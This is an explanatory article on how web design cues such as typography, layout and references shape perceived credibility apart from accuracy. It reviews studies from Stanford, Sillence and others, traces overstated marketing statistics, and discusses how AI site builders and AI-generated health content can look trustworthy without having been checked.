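# How web design makes a site look credible, and how AI-generated sites exploit it

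## Credibility, design cues and AI site builders

Web credibility is how believable a website seems to its readers, and a good part of it comes from how the site looks. Suppose someone who has just started taking a blood-pressure drug searches for which foods to avoid and finds a health page from an organisation they have never heard of. The page has clean, readable type, a calm blue and grey colour scheme, a small logo in the top corner and a list of references at the end. These features make the page seem carefully produced, but it would look the same whether or not anyone had checked the advice against a medical source.

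Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information*, reviewed 37 studies in which patients, carers and other members of the public explained how they judge health information online. Participants said that soft colours, a professional appearance, a brand logo and the number of references counted in a page's favour.

References look like the most solid of these cues, because a reader can look them up. A writer at McGill University checked every scientific reference listed in the most popular videos of four AI-generated health channels, and only five of the 65 were real. The fake ones usually gave a real journal, volume and issue number for a paper that didn't exist, so a reader glancing at them would probably not have noticed. The four video channels were hand-picked, so this result can't be generalized to health websites. Still, a reference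 list can impress a reader who never checks it. As early as 2002, the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab's *Stanford Guidelines for Web Credibility* advised site owners to cite and link to their sources partly because doing so shows confidence in the material, even if nobody follows the links.

### Credibility and reliability

The usual definition of credibility comes from *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999), which describes it as believability, a perceived quality that "doesn't reside in an object, a person, or a piece of information". Its two main components are trustworthiness, the impression that a source is well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased, and expertise, the impression that it is knowledgeable, experienced and competent. A reader can perceive one without the other. Among the people in Sun and colleagues' review, for example, some regarded drug companies'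 websites as official, while others thought that the companies' financial interests made the information biased. Trustworthiness and expertise each came up in 31 of the 37 studies in the review, which gives the definition some independent support. Objectivity, which Tseng and Fogg would have counted as part of trustworthiness, came up in 30.

Reliability is how accurate a site's content is, whatever readers think of it. Sbaffi and Rowley (2017), in *Trust and Credibility in Web-Based Health Information*, a review of 73 articles, quote an earlier definition that treats credibility as readers' judgment, "not necessarily equivalent to the actual quality of the information". The blood-pressure page may be credible even if it is wrong, and a hospital's accurate leaflet may look abandoned because it is badly formatted. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026)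 applies the same distinction to influencers and AI-generated "doctors", whose familiarity or apparent expertise doesn't show whether their medical claims are accurate.

*Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson's survey of the concept across several disciplines, draws on the information scholar Patrick Wilson to explain why readers use credibility when they need reliability. Wilson argued that people know about the world beyond their own lives only from what others have told them, so they have to decide whom to believe. Someone who could already judge the advice about food and blood pressure would have little need to search for it. Most readers can't judge whether information agrees with accepted science, which may help explain why accuracy in this sense came up as a criterion in only 12 of the studies that Sun and colleagues reviewed.

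Readers therefore use credibility as a substitute for reliability, and they can err in either direction. Tseng and Fogg call it the gullibility error when people believe a computer product that does not deserve it, and the incredulity error when they reject one that would have helped them. People who lack expertise in a subject are more prone to gullibility, and experts to incredulity. The few studies behind this pattern dealt with things like traffic advice and automated control systems, so it may not apply to websites, though it fits the health page reasonably well. Distrusting every attractive site would not solve the problem, because readers would then reject the good pharmacist's page along with the bad one.

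Researchers do not consistently distinguish trust from credibility. For Tseng and Fogg, trust is about dependability and credibility is about believability. Rieh and Danielson add that trust usually involves accepting some risk: a reader may find a page believable but still not follow its diet advice. Sbaffi and Rowley found that the articles they reviewed made little distinction between the terms, and that the questionnaires were just as inconsistent. One team measured the credibility of health sites with 22 items, including whether a site was "colourful" or "bold", while another measured trust with 55 items. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers have the same term in their titles.

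Tseng and Fogg also distinguish four ways in which a source comes to seem credible:

- Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as the belief that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not.
- Reputed credibility rests on what third parties have reported, for instance a prize, a title or a link from another site.
- Surface credibility rests on simple inspection, as when people judge a book by its cover.
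- Experienced credibility rests on first-hand dealings over time.

Readers have no past experience with an unfamiliar website, and they often don't know its reputation unless they leave the page to look it up. They have to judge its credibility from general assumptions and surface features, including its design.

### Design cues, identity cues and content

A design cue is a visible feature, such as typeface, spacing or layout, from which a reader infers something about the site. Fogg argued in a short 2003 paper, *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, that an element of a page affects credibility only if the reader notices it and then makes a judgment about it. A broken link, for example, doesn't harm a site's credibility until somebody clicks on it and concludes that the owner has neglected the site. Two readers can take different cues from the same page.

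The main design cues are these:

- typography: the choice of typeface, its size and its contrast with the background;
- white space: the empty area around and between the blocks of a page;
- layout: how those blocks sit in relation to one another;
- colour;
- images, including illustrations and icons;
- consistency: whether buttons, headings and spacing stay the same from page to page;
- navigation: the menus, links and site maps by which readers find their way.

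The evidence for the items on this list is uneven. Clear layout or design is the feature that Sbaffi and Rowley found most often, with 17 studies linking it to higher trust or credibility. In Sun and colleagues' review, relevant illustrations helped a site, while poor, inappropriate or too many graphics hurt it. *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), the large Stanford study of readers' comments, put layout, typography, white space, images and colour under "design look" but counted navigation separately, as part of how a site organises its information. Navigation still belongs with the design cues because a designer or a piece of software can supply good menus without knowing whether the site's content is true.

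An identity cue is a feature that a publisher uses to claim a particular identity. Examples include bylines, credentials, postal addresses, logos, domain names and staff photographs. Researchers often classify these as design features. Sbaffi and Rowley list contact details and the authority of the site's owner among "website design features", and Sun and colleagues group the brand logo with the graphics. The Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab separated identity cues from design, with one guideline for professional design and others for showing that a real organisation and real people are behind the site.

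Identity cues are better kept separate from design cues, because an outsider can check them. Someone can find out whether an address belongs to the publisher or whether a named doctor wrote the article, but a typeface offers nothing comparable to check. Logos are harder to classify because they are both pictures and claims of identity. A well-known hospital could confirm or deny that a logo is its own, whereas an invented logo for an unknown institute gives a reader very little to check and is mostly decoration. Readers can also infer too much from domain names. Some of the readers in Sun and colleagues' review counted ".com" against a site and took ".org" as a good sign, although anyone can register a ".org" address.

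Identity cues can mislead even when readers can check them. 404 Media's *Company offering 100 human written never AI peer review is entirely AI* describes Research Gold, a company whose site presented real people as its methodologists. Their photos were identical to the ones on their LinkedIn profiles, and one even included a graphic saying that the person was looking for work. One of them told the reporter that the company was using their name, photo and bio without permission.

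Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* describes "Dr. Kim Bado", billed as a surgeon and health expert, who fronted a set of health videos and helped to sell more than half a dozen books. The reporters found that a real physician was behind the accounts, using a false name. The physician's medical qualification did not settle whether the advice was sound.

The third thing on a page is the content, meaning the statements that a reader might act on. Only content can be accurate or inaccurate. Of the 165 features in Sun and colleagues' review, 85 concerned content, 42 design and 38 the source. But readers can take in many of those 85 without weighing a single claim: bullet points, headings, correct spelling, technical vocabulary, a long list of references. Readers who pay attention to the text are therefore not necessarily checking it. Some readers made a similar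 mistake about quality seals, which the review counts among the source features. They assumed that a seal certified accuracy, though the guidelines behind such seals do not really involve checking it.

### What an AI site builder does

An AI site builder turns a written description of a site's purpose and feel into a working website, often including its text and images. Webflow says its builder produces a professional, multi-page site in minutes, even for people with little or no experience of web design. The software proposes a set of pages and sections, fills them with written content and applies a theme that governs colours, typography, images, buttons and spacing. Changing the theme changes every page at once, so the design stays consistent without the discipline a designer used to need. Wix says its AI also chooses colour schemes, fonts and images to create a professional visual style.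 Together, these tools can supply every design cue listed above.

They can also write the text, and the companies are more careful about this. Microsoft's *AI website builders*, an introduction to this kind of product, calls human input "essential for reviewing accuracy" after the software drafts the text. Automattic's *AI Guidelines*, from the owner of WordPress.com, warn that AI output could be "just plain false" and hold users responsible for it as if they had written it themselves. This leaves customers to check the text, but they get a finished design whether or not they do.

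### Three kinds of publisher

Unchecked content reaches the web through people with very different intentions, and it helps to separate three of them.

The deceiver wants readers to believe something false, usually about who is behind the site. Research Gold, as 404 Media describes it, is an example, because its staff page used faces and biographies copied from strangers, which doesn't happen by accident.

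A bulk publisher wants views, and it gets them by publishing in volume. It has no particular falsehood to promote and does not much care whether its material is true. The video channels in the McGill University article look like this type. One of them, Senior Secrets, had more than 17 million views. Some of what a bulk publisher puts out will be correct, but only by luck, because nobody involved is trying to find out what is true.

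The well-meaning publisher wants to be accurate but has not checked the content. For example, a physiotherapist might ask an AI site builder for a clinic website, read and like the home page, and publish the whole site, including a page of back pain exercises that no one at the clinic has read closely. Automattic points to a worse case. Its AI may write placeholder testimonials for a business, which the owner should always replace with authentic ones. An owner who forgets publishes the same kind of fake praise a deceiver would, but without meaning to mislead anyone.

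All three could type a similar request into the same tool and get a similar page. A reader cannot tell from the page what its creator intended. The boundaries between the groups are also unclear, since the physician behind "Dr. Kim Bado" could arguably belong to more than one.

The distinction still matters because the publishers fail different tests. Looking up the people and the address will often expose a deceiver, who has to invent or borrow them. The physiotherapist will pass that test easily because the clinic and the name on its door are real, but the exercises may still be wrong. A reader deciding whether to rely on a site therefore needs to check its claims separately from who is behind it.

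Someone who builds a site with AI should make sure that its finished look does not lead readers to assume more checking than anyone has done. Unlike readers, the builder knows what has been checked. WiscWeb (2026), the University of Wisconsin's web publishing service, advises its site authors to pause when they are unsure what a piece of AI-generated content is doing, and to ask for help when they are unsure whether it is accurate.

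## What readers notice when they judge a website

In 2002 the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab studied what people notice when they judge a site's credibility. Consumer WebWatch, a project of the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, commissioned the research. In a poll earlier that year, people had said they cared about things like privacy policies, and Consumer WebWatch wanted to know whether they looked for such things in practice.

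### The Stanford study

Fogg and colleagues picked 100 live websites, ten in each of ten categories: e-commerce, entertainment, finance, health, news, nonprofits, opinion or review, search engines, sports and travel. They chose both well-known and obscure sites, with designs of varying quality. They recruited participants through ten charities, promising a $5 donation for each supporter who took part, and 2,684 people completed the task. Software assigned each person a random category and two sites from it. Participants visited both, chose the one they found more credible and could explain why.

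This produced 2,440 comments. Two coders sorted them by topic, and a third settled disagreements. One comment could count under several topics, so a remark that a site looked professional but seemed biased counted under both design look and information bias.

The look of a site's design was the most common topic, mentioned in 46.1% of comments. The structure of the information followed at 28.5%, and its scope or focus at 25.1%. The motive of the organisation behind the site came up in 15.5% of comments, the accuracy of the information in 14.3%, and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy. The coders also looked for remarks about whether a site corrected its mistakes but found none.

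The comments about design were often frank. One man admitted that his reason was superficial. One site was a soothing green, "sort of like money", and the other was a jarring purple. Another participant wrote only that a site "just looks more credible". Comments about accuracy tended to come from people who already knew something about the subject. An employee of AOL Time Warner, for example, trusted a news site because its article quoted an internal company memo correctly.

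The share of comments that mentioned design look ranged from 38.1% for opinion and review sites to 54.6% for finance sites, with news at 39.6% and health at 41.8%. Other topics varied much more. Bias came up in 30.2% of comments on news sites but only 1.9% of those on travel sites, and the operator's identity came up in 28.9% of comments on nonprofits. People commented on looks for every type of site, but mostly asked about bias or who ran the site when the type of site gave them a reason to. On finance sites, only 8.0% of comments mentioned accuracy. The researchers suggested that people may not have known enough about finance to judge the information, and so relied more on appearance, reputation and motive.

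### What the 46.1% measures

The 46.1% figure is a share of comments, including both complaints and praise. A comment that a site looked flashy, "like a used-car salesman", counted toward it just as much as one admiring the layout. In their summary, Fogg and colleagues instead describe the figure as "nearly half of all consumers".

The figure also doesn't measure how much design affected anyone's judgment. Someone might choose the American Red Cross because they know the name but write about the colours, or respond to a tidy layout without realising it and never mention it. To measure the effect of design, researchers have to change a page's appearance while keeping its content the same, but the Stanford team used live sites that differed in both.

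The share might also be lower among people with more at stake, since the participants were helping a charity and most had no pressing need for the information. Fogg and colleagues cite the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people without strong motivation rely on peripheral cues such as appearance. They expected more involved readers to still use design, but less. Design look was also probably the broadest category, which would have raised its count. Comparing two sites side by side may draw attention to visual differences that someone visiting only one would miss.

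Fogg and colleagues reply that people browse most of the web just as casually, moving quickly from page to page, so a low-stakes task may be fairly realistic. That defence is reasonable for ordinary browsing but less convincing for someone with a new blood-pressure prescription, who has a good reason to read closely. The sample is also a problem, because participants who gave their details spent nearly 20 hours a week online, more than five times the average the researchers quote for the time. The researchers asked readers to treat the percentages as approximations.

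Slick sites often drew negative comments, including one from a person who thought a marketing team had designed the site. The researchers speculated that a site first has to look professional enough, and that other features matter more after that. They did not test this directly, but a later study of women looking for health advice gives it some support.

### Fifteen experts on the same sites

In *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) had 15 experts, eight in health and seven in finance, judge the same health and finance sites. Each expert compared the ten sites in their field in five random pairs, then ranked all ten, commenting along the way. The researchers coded these comments with almost the same categories as in the larger study. The table shows how often each topic came up, with the larger study's participants listed as consumers.

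| Share of comments mentioning | Health: consumers | Health: experts | Finance: consumers | Finance: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design look | 41.8% | 7.6% | 54.6% | 16.4% |
| Name, reputation or affiliation | 16.5% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| Scope or focus of information | 33.0% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 40.3% |
| Company motive | 17.8% | 22.7% | 21.0% | 35.8% |
| Information bias | 14.8% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 29.9% |
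| Information accuracy | 18.7% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

Stanford and colleagues concluded that the experts evaluated content carefully while consumers relied heavily on visual appeal. The finance experts fit that description fairly well. They asked how much a site taught investors, whether its advice was balanced and what the company stood to gain from it. The health experts were more interested in who was behind a site. All eight health experts ranked the National Institutes of Health first, and one of them wrote, "I don't have to look at their Web site (although I did!)". About a quarter of the health experts' comments were about whether a site cited its sources.

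The experts hardly ever mentioned accuracy itself. For the health experts, this is partly because the researchers coded remarks about sources separately, but the finance experts made no comments in either category. So the experts used shortcuts too. Their shortcuts were better because they relied on reputation, which exists outside the page, where a publisher cannot simply design it. When the researchers asked how they would verify a doubtful statement, both groups said they would search the web, write to the original source or consult a reputable third party, which is close to what teachers now call lateral reading.

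Despite these different reasons, the two groups ranked the sites in much the same order. The rank correlation between their lists was about 0.86 for health and 0.82 for finance, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The better sites in this selection may also have looked better, or the consumers may have recognised names like the Mayo Clinic and written about the layout anyway. The data don't show which explanation is right, but either way, a reader who talks mostly about design is not necessarily making a bad choice.

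The biggest disagreement was over ShareBuilder, an online stockbroker, which consumers ranked third and the experts seventh. One consumer liked the picture of a smiling man because it made the page look like an advertisement for a bank, and thought the organised layout suggested a company with "less to hide". The experts thought the site encouraged frequent trading and told investors little about whether that was wise. ShareBuilder offered a real service, so this is not a case of deception, but it shows that a good layout can make a company seem open regardless of what it discloses.

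The contrast between experts and consumers is probably larger in the table than in ordinary life. The experts gave their names, received $100 each with another $100 for a charity, and knew that Consumers Union, the organisation behind *Consumer Reports*, was involved. The researchers mentioned Consumers Union partly to encourage thoughtful comments. The consumers earned $5 for a charity and did not know about Consumer WebWatch's role. A named professional is unlikely to write that they preferred a site for its colour. The expert samples are also small. The percentages fit a total of about 66 comments from each group of experts, so the 7.6% for design look among health experts is about five comments.

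*Please advise*, a later paper on how people use the internet for health and financial advice, criticises earlier work for asking students to act as consumers or relying on artificial search tasks. Its two studies looked at "genuine" consumers, including people who had used online advice, and found that they trusted sites for similar reasons to experts. Some of the difference between the Stanford consumers and the experts may therefore come from how much each group cared about the answer, rather than how much they knew.

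Stanford and colleagues also asked their experts to rate individual features on a scale from −3 (much less believable) to +3 (much more believable), and compared the results with ratings from an earlier survey of 1,400 consumers. Looking professionally designed scored 1.54 among consumers, 1.13 among health experts and 1.71 among finance experts. When asked about it, the finance experts valued a professional look at least as much as consumers did, although they brought it up much less often.

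### Prominence and interpretation

Fogg's Prominence-Interpretation Theory is an attempt to explain this sort of mismatch between what people say matters and what they mention. As Fogg describes it, a reader assesses a site in repeated steps:

1. The reader notices some element of the page. The likelihood of this, called prominence, depends on how involved the reader is, the topic of the site, the task, the reader's experience, and individual differences such as literacy.
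2. The reader takes it as a good or a bad sign. This interpretation depends on the reader's assumptions, knowledge and situation. A pop-up advertisement may annoy someone hurrying to book a flight at work but interest the same person when they are browsing for holiday ideas at home.
3. The effect of the element on credibility is its prominence multiplied by its interpretation.
4. The reader moves on to other elements, building up an overall impression, until they are satisfied or run out of time.

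The multiplication in the third step explains the puzzle about privacy policies. If nobody notices an element, its prominence is zero and so is its effect, however highly people would value it if they saw it. The telephone poll that preceded the Stanford study asked people how important a privacy policy was, which is a question about interpretation, and they said it was vital. Only 29% of the same respondents said they trusted websites that sell products or services, according to Consumer Reports' *A Matter of Trust*. But when people looked at actual sites in the Stanford study, they almost never noticed the privacy policy. Finance experts also gave privacy policies a very high rating of 2.43, yet none of their comments on the sites mentioned privacy.

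Consumers rated a privacy policy at 1.21, not far below the 1.54 for professional design. If the share of comments mentioning a feature stands in for the likelihood of noticing it, multiplying that share by the rating gives a rough estimate of the feature's effect. Design look has an effect of 0.461 × 1.54, or about 0.71, while a privacy policy has less than 0.01 × 1.21, or about 0.01. The effect of design look is therefore roughly sixty times as large. This is only an illustration, because the ratings and comments come from different people, some of the comments on design were negative, and nobody comments on everything they notice.

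The theory also suggests why unchecked content is hard to spot. When nobody has reviewed the content, or the site has no corrections policy, there is nothing on the page for a reader to notice. A few of the Stanford participants did remark on missing items, such as a phone number, but they had to think of looking for them first, which they didn't have to do to see the typeface and photographs.

Fogg calls the theory preliminary, and it is easier to apply after the fact than to test. He uses it to explain a 1999 experiment in which typographical errors damaged a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. He says involved readers notice more errors. But they might just as well notice the same errors and judge them more harshly, which would be a change in interpretation. Unless researchers separately measure which errors readers notice and how harshly they judge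 them, the theory fits either result. It is still a useful reminder that surveys of what people value can't predict what they will do on a real page.

### Rejecting a site and trusting one

The Stanford participants had little personal interest in the sites they judged. Sillence, Briggs and colleagues (2004), in *Trust and Mistrust of Online Health Sites*, instead studied 15 women at various stages of the menopause, all of whom wanted to know more about it. Deciding whether to take hormone replacement therapy was difficult at the time, because researchers had stopped part of a major trial ahead of schedule in 2002 after it linked the treatment to an increase in breast cancer.

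The women came to an internet café in Newcastle upon Tyne for four two-hour sessions over four weeks. In the first and last sessions they searched freely, and in the other two they visited sites the researchers had chosen. They kept logbooks, spoke their thoughts aloud during some of their searches and then discussed the sites as a group. Sillence and colleagues transcribed what the women said and separated comments about sites they had rejected from comments about sites they had selected and trusted.

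Design accounted for 94% of the women's comments about rejecting a site, but only 17% of their comments about sites they trusted. The rest were about content. The women often left a site they disliked without going beyond its home page. One said she couldn't wait to get out of a site with an "insipid green" background. When they described their favourite sites, they talked about clear explanations, unbiased information, a wide range of topics and advice that seemed meant for women like them.

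Sillence and colleagues explain this with a model in which trust develops in stages:

- In the first stage, a reader with a long list of search results screens the sites quickly and discards most of them on the basis of general impressions, especially of their design.
- In the second stage, the reader examines the content of the few that remain.
- In the third stage, which may take months, the reader returns to a site, combines its advice with other sources and may develop a lasting relationship with it.

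The four weeks covered only the first two stages. If the model is right, earlier researchers who disagreed about whether design or content mattered more may have been studying different stages. The model also fits the Stanford team's idea of a threshold, since most of the team's participants probably never got far beyond the first stage.

The percentages need some care, however. Sillence and colleagues counted unsuitable site names, pop-up adverts, poor search facilities and "too much text" as design, though several of these have little to do with visual appearance. One participant distrusted Netdoctor because its name sounded like an IT company's. They counted relevant illustrations as content, though many researchers would call them design. They do not report how many comments the percentages represent. They acknowledge that people in a group discussion might stress content to appear thoughtful,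 but argue that the logbooks matched what the women said and that the women were happy to talk about design.

Design may still have influenced the women after they began to read, despite the drop from 94% to 17%. By then they had already discarded the sites that looked bad, so the remaining sites probably all looked acceptable and there was less about their design to mention. A pleasant layout could also have made the text seem more believable without anybody remarking on it.

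When they read the content, some of the women compared information across sites, and they quickly noticed sponsorship, even in the small print. They distrusted sites sponsored by pharmaceutical companies, although earlier researchers had recommended such sites for their accuracy on the menopause. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it may have led them away from correct information. An AI site builder can now supply many of the features that won their trust, such as simple language, frequently asked questions and a broad choice of topics, so a site may get through the second stage as easily as the first.

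### Where the 94% and 75% claims come from

People soon began to overstate this research. Eight days after the Stanford report was released, Holovaty (2002), in *Study links Web design with credibility*, told his readers that the majority of web users considered design more important than the credibility of the content. But 46.1% is not a majority, and the figure counts comments rather than users. Fogg encouraged the stronger reading when he told a reporter, in InternetNews' *Study*, that looking good was "the primary test" of a site's credibility, though the report itself is more cautious. About two years later, Bokardo's *How does Web Credibility Relate to Web Design?* questioned whether the study supported designers who used it to argue for the importance of visuals.

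Two other statistics have since spread through marketing websites. AlphaGraphics (2014), a printing and marketing company, says that first impressions are "94% design-related" and that 75% of users admit to judging a company's credibility by its website's design.

The first comes from Sillence and colleagues. ConversionXL's *Is your website visually distracting* attributes the 94% to British researchers who studied trust in online health sites, and its description of their question closely resembles the abstract of the menopause study. Other companies have lost track of the figure's origin. Readz, for instance, follows the same claim with a reference to a "Kinesis Inc study".

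In a study by Sillence and colleagues of 15 women looking for menopause advice, design in a broad sense made up 94% of comments about rejected sites and 17% of comments about trusted ones. Marketers are right that the study connects design with first impressions, but the 94% doesn't measure how often a good design made a good first impression. Sase Creative's *5 Research Stats that Prove Web Design is Critical to Brand Perception* describes the 15 women correctly, but its heading claims that "94% of people" call design the leading reason for rejecting or distrusting a site. The figure can't be a share of the women in the study, because 14 of them would be 93% and all 15 would be 100%. Marketers who cite the 94% rarely include the 17%, which would weaken their sales pitch.

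The 75% claim has no traceable source. AlphaGraphics credits it to web credibility research from Stanford, and Aspiration Marketing's *What Makes a Website Feel Credible Within the First Few Seconds* credits it to Stanford University, but neither names a study. The 2002 Stanford report contains no such finding. It mentions 75% only when explaining its scoring, in which a site that wins 75% of its comparisons scores +0.50. The Stanford guideline on visual design, reproduced in Fogg's *What Makes a Website Credible?* (2003), states that people quickly evaluate a site by its visual design alone, but gives no percentage. The figure could come from other Stanford work, but until someone identifies that work, there is no good basis for citing the figure as a Stanford result.

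Newer figures of this kind have a known source but are not much better evidence. Clutch, which lists web design agencies for hire, reports that 87% of consumers have immediately left a website because it didn't look trustworthy, and that 83% judge a site's credibility in under 20 seconds. Both figures rely on people's accounts of their own habits, which may not match what they do, as when people told pollsters in 2002 that they cared about privacy policies.

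## What experiments show about design and trust

The Stanford and menopause studies recorded what people said about websites. In an experiment, researchers can instead change a page's design while keeping the text the same, or show the page too briefly for anyone to read. Most experiments on web design are small, and some of the most famous measured how much people liked a page rather than whether they trusted it.

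### Judgments in a twentieth of a second

Lindgaard, Fernandes and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Attention web designers* that a designer has about 50 milliseconds to make a good first impression. They ran three studies in which people rated the visual appeal of homepages. Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues (2012) summarise the results in *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites*. In the first study, 22 people rated 100 homepages twice, seeing each for half a second, and the two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. In the second, 31 people rated pages after half a second and again with unlimited time, and the correlation was 0.98. In the third, with 40 people, ratings after 50 milliseconds agreed with those after half a second almost as closely.

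The researchers in these studies didn't ask participants about trust. Their results show that people quickly decide whether a page looks nice and that more time rarely changes the average judgement. Even these quick judgements may depend on the situation. In a later experiment by van Schaik and Ling, which Tuch and colleagues also summarise, people preferred the more attractive pages after a brief look only if the researchers had given them no context for looking.

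Two other teams did ask about trust at 50 milliseconds. Albert and colleagues (2009) showed 64 people 50 homepages, twice each. The homepages' average trust ratings in the two rounds correlated significantly, but according to Tuch and colleagues, only about half of the participants were consistent from one round to the next. An average can be stable even when many individual ratings are close to guesses, because the guesses cancel out.

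*An exploration of relations between visual appeal, trustworthiness and perceived usability* (Lindgaard, Dudek and colleagues, 2011) found more consistency. People rated homepages for appeal, trustworthiness and ease of use, again after 50 milliseconds. All three ratings were stable, and appeal largely drove the other two. The researchers thought people still processed the harder judgments differently, using somewhat different visual features. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, the pages people found most appealing were dense and full of graphics, while those they found most trustworthy had a balanced layout and a moderate amount of graphics for the amount of text.

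The two teams may have disagreed because their participants had different amounts of time to take in each page. An image stays in a viewer's perception for about a quarter of a second after it leaves the screen, so researchers often follow it with a pattern of random dots, called a mask, to cut the viewing short. Albert and colleagues used a mask. Lindgaard and colleagues did not use one in the 48-person experiment on trustworthiness, so its participants may have had several times longer than 50 milliseconds to take in each page. The team did use a mask when it repeated its appeal study, and the results were much the same as before.

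People can evidently rate how much they trust a site after a glance when a researcher asks them to, and the rating mostly reflects how attractive they find the page. Participants in these experiments didn't have to rely on their ratings, and it is unclear whether they would have formed a view about trust if they hadn't been asked.

Tuch and colleagues studied what makes a web page appealing at first glance. They used homepages of companies that their Swiss participants hardly knew, and sorted them by visual complexity and by prototypicality, which is how closely a page resembles a typical company website. In the first study, 59 people rated the beauty of 119 pages from 1 to 9. After 50 milliseconds, simple pages that looked typical scored 5.52 on average, while simple but unusual pages scored 4.34. Complex pages scored poorly whether they looked typical (4.59) or not (4.38). In a second study,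 with 82 people, both features affected ratings after 17 milliseconds, though complexity had the stronger effect then. A clean, conventional layout therefore has an advantage, at least in attractiveness, before visitors have read any of the text.

### The same content in a better design

In 2008, David Robins and Jason Holmes tested how design affects credibility. They made 21 pairs of pages, each with a more and a less attractive version of the same site, and asked 20 people to rate their credibility without a time limit. Tuch and colleagues report that people judged the content more credible when the design was more attractive. The content was the same in both versions, so differences in information can't explain the result. With only 20 participants, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, which must also depend on how plain the researchers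 made the less attractive versions.

Two years later, the same researchers tested real health sites. In *Consumer health information on the Web*, Robins, Holmes and Stansbury (2010) showed 34 people over the age of 35 screenshots of 31 sites, for 2.8 seconds each. The participants first rated the visual design of every site, then saw the screenshots again in a different order and rated how credible the information was. The researchers concluded that the two sets of ratings were significantly similar, with sites that scored well for design also tending to score well for credibility. But when they checked each site separately to see whether the people who liked its design also found it more credible, the correlation was significant for only eight of the 31.

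In *Consumer Health Information Websites with High Visual Design Ratings*, a published review of the study, the medical librarian Kelly (2010) argued that a correlation study needs at least 50 people, and that it would take 124 to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.30. The standard formula for a simple correlation gives about 85, but the study's 34 participants are too few by either standard. Kelly also pointed out that 23 of the 31 sites (74%) showed no significant correlation, which "would appear to invalidate" the conclusion that design matters for credibility.

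These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If the sample was too small to detect a moderate correlation, then failing to detect one on 23 sites is only weak evidence that none existed. With 34 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.30 would produce a significant result only about four times in ten. Eight of the 31 sites had significant results, while chance would normally produce only one or two.

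That defence is incomplete, because the same 34 people rated every site. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which alone would make design and credibility ratings rise and fall together. Participants were also asked about design first, so they may have had it in mind when they rated credibility. The sites were real and their names were visible. Kelly reports that design and credibility ratings both tended to be lower for sites with less traffic, so some participants may have given high marks to sites they knew. The 2008 experiment is smaller, but it gives clearer evidence that design itself makes a difference.

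A better design may make a page seem more credible without making readers more likely to believe its claims. Harris, Sillence and Briggs tested this in *The Effect of Credibility-Related Design Cues on Responses to a Web-Based Message* with 85 women, mostly psychology students. All read the same accurate text about alcohol and breast cancer, in the same layout. One randomly chosen group saw it with two quality seals, and the other saw it with adverts, drug-company sponsorship and a donation button.

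The women who saw the seals rated the site higher than those who saw the adverts, both for design (12.9 against 11.6, on a scale from 4 to 20) and for impartiality (13.5 against 12.3). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they accepted that alcohol raises the risk of breast cancer, how vulnerable they felt or whether they intended to drink less. The group with the adverts remembered slightly more of the text.

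A week later, the researchers asked the women how much they had drunk since. Among the heavier drinkers, those who had seen the seals reported cutting down more than those who had seen the adverts. Harris and colleagues see this as evidence of a subtle, delayed effect. They may be right, but this is one positive result among many measures, it relies on the women's own reports, and only 22 of the 85 had been drinking more than the recommended limit at the start. Readers can also learn something about who is behind a site from its seals and adverts, so these are not purely matters of design. The immediate results are still a good reason not to treat a credibility score as a measure of what people come to believe.

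### Articles that nobody could read

Wobbrock, Hattatoglu and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach to Robins and Holmes in *The Goldilocks zone*. They tried to remove all the content from news articles and see whether people would still find some more believable than others.

In the first study, researchers measured 100 articles from 20 of the most popular American news sites, recording features such as type size, length and number of images. They then wrote software that generated pages within the same range. The text was "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, and the images and videos were coloured blurs. Thirty-one undergraduates each looked at 24 of these pages and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would believe an article that looked like this if it had real content.

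Pages with a video scored higher than pages without one, and pages with three or six images scored higher than pages with none. Large type lowered the ratings, while small and medium type did about equally well. The number of links had no detectable effect, and neither did the choice between serif type, which has small strokes at the ends of the letters (as in Times New Roman), and sans serif type. Some effects depended on each other. For example, the number of images mattered most when the article was short.

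One participant said she disliked big headlines because "a lot of clickbait articles have huge titles". With no meaningful text to judge, she reasonably relied on her experience of what bad articles look like. The study's main weakness is that participants had to rate the believability of meaningless text, so they could only use its appearance. The results therefore don't show how much appearance would matter next to a real claim.

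In the second study, Wobbrock and colleagues used 200 real articles. Half came from five outlets that they classed as fact-based: CNN, the *Guardian*, the *India Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The rest came from seven questionable outlets, such as InfoWars and Breitbart, and six satirical ones, such as The Onion. The researchers removed names, brands and advertisements, and avoided articles with outlandish claims or shocking pictures. Thirty university students each watched 100 articles scroll past at 5,600 words a minute, about 20 times normal reading speed. An article of average length took about seven seconds to scroll past.

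The students rated articles from the fact-based outlets as more believable on average than those from the questionable or satirical ones, and they rated the fact-based articles faster. However, the outlets' scores overlapped considerably. The *India Times*, the lowest-rated fact-based outlet, averaged 4.08 out of 7, below both Breitbart at 4.49 and the satirical site Real News Right Now at 4.46.

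### The "Goldilocks zone"

Wobbrock and colleagues named their main conclusion after the girl in the fairy tale who wants her porridge neither too hot nor too cold. They argue that an article looks most believable when its features are moderate and in balance with one another. Combining the two studies, they describe the extremes like this:

| Feature | Least believable | Most believable |
|---|---|---|
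| Length | Under 400 or over 2,500 words | 1,100 to 2,250 words |
| Images | None or one, or more than eight | Three to seven, depending on length |
| Body type | Very small or very large, sans serif | Medium (13 to 15 pixels), serif |

In interviews, eight of the 30 students in the second study said, without prompting, that a balance between pictures and text made an article more credible.

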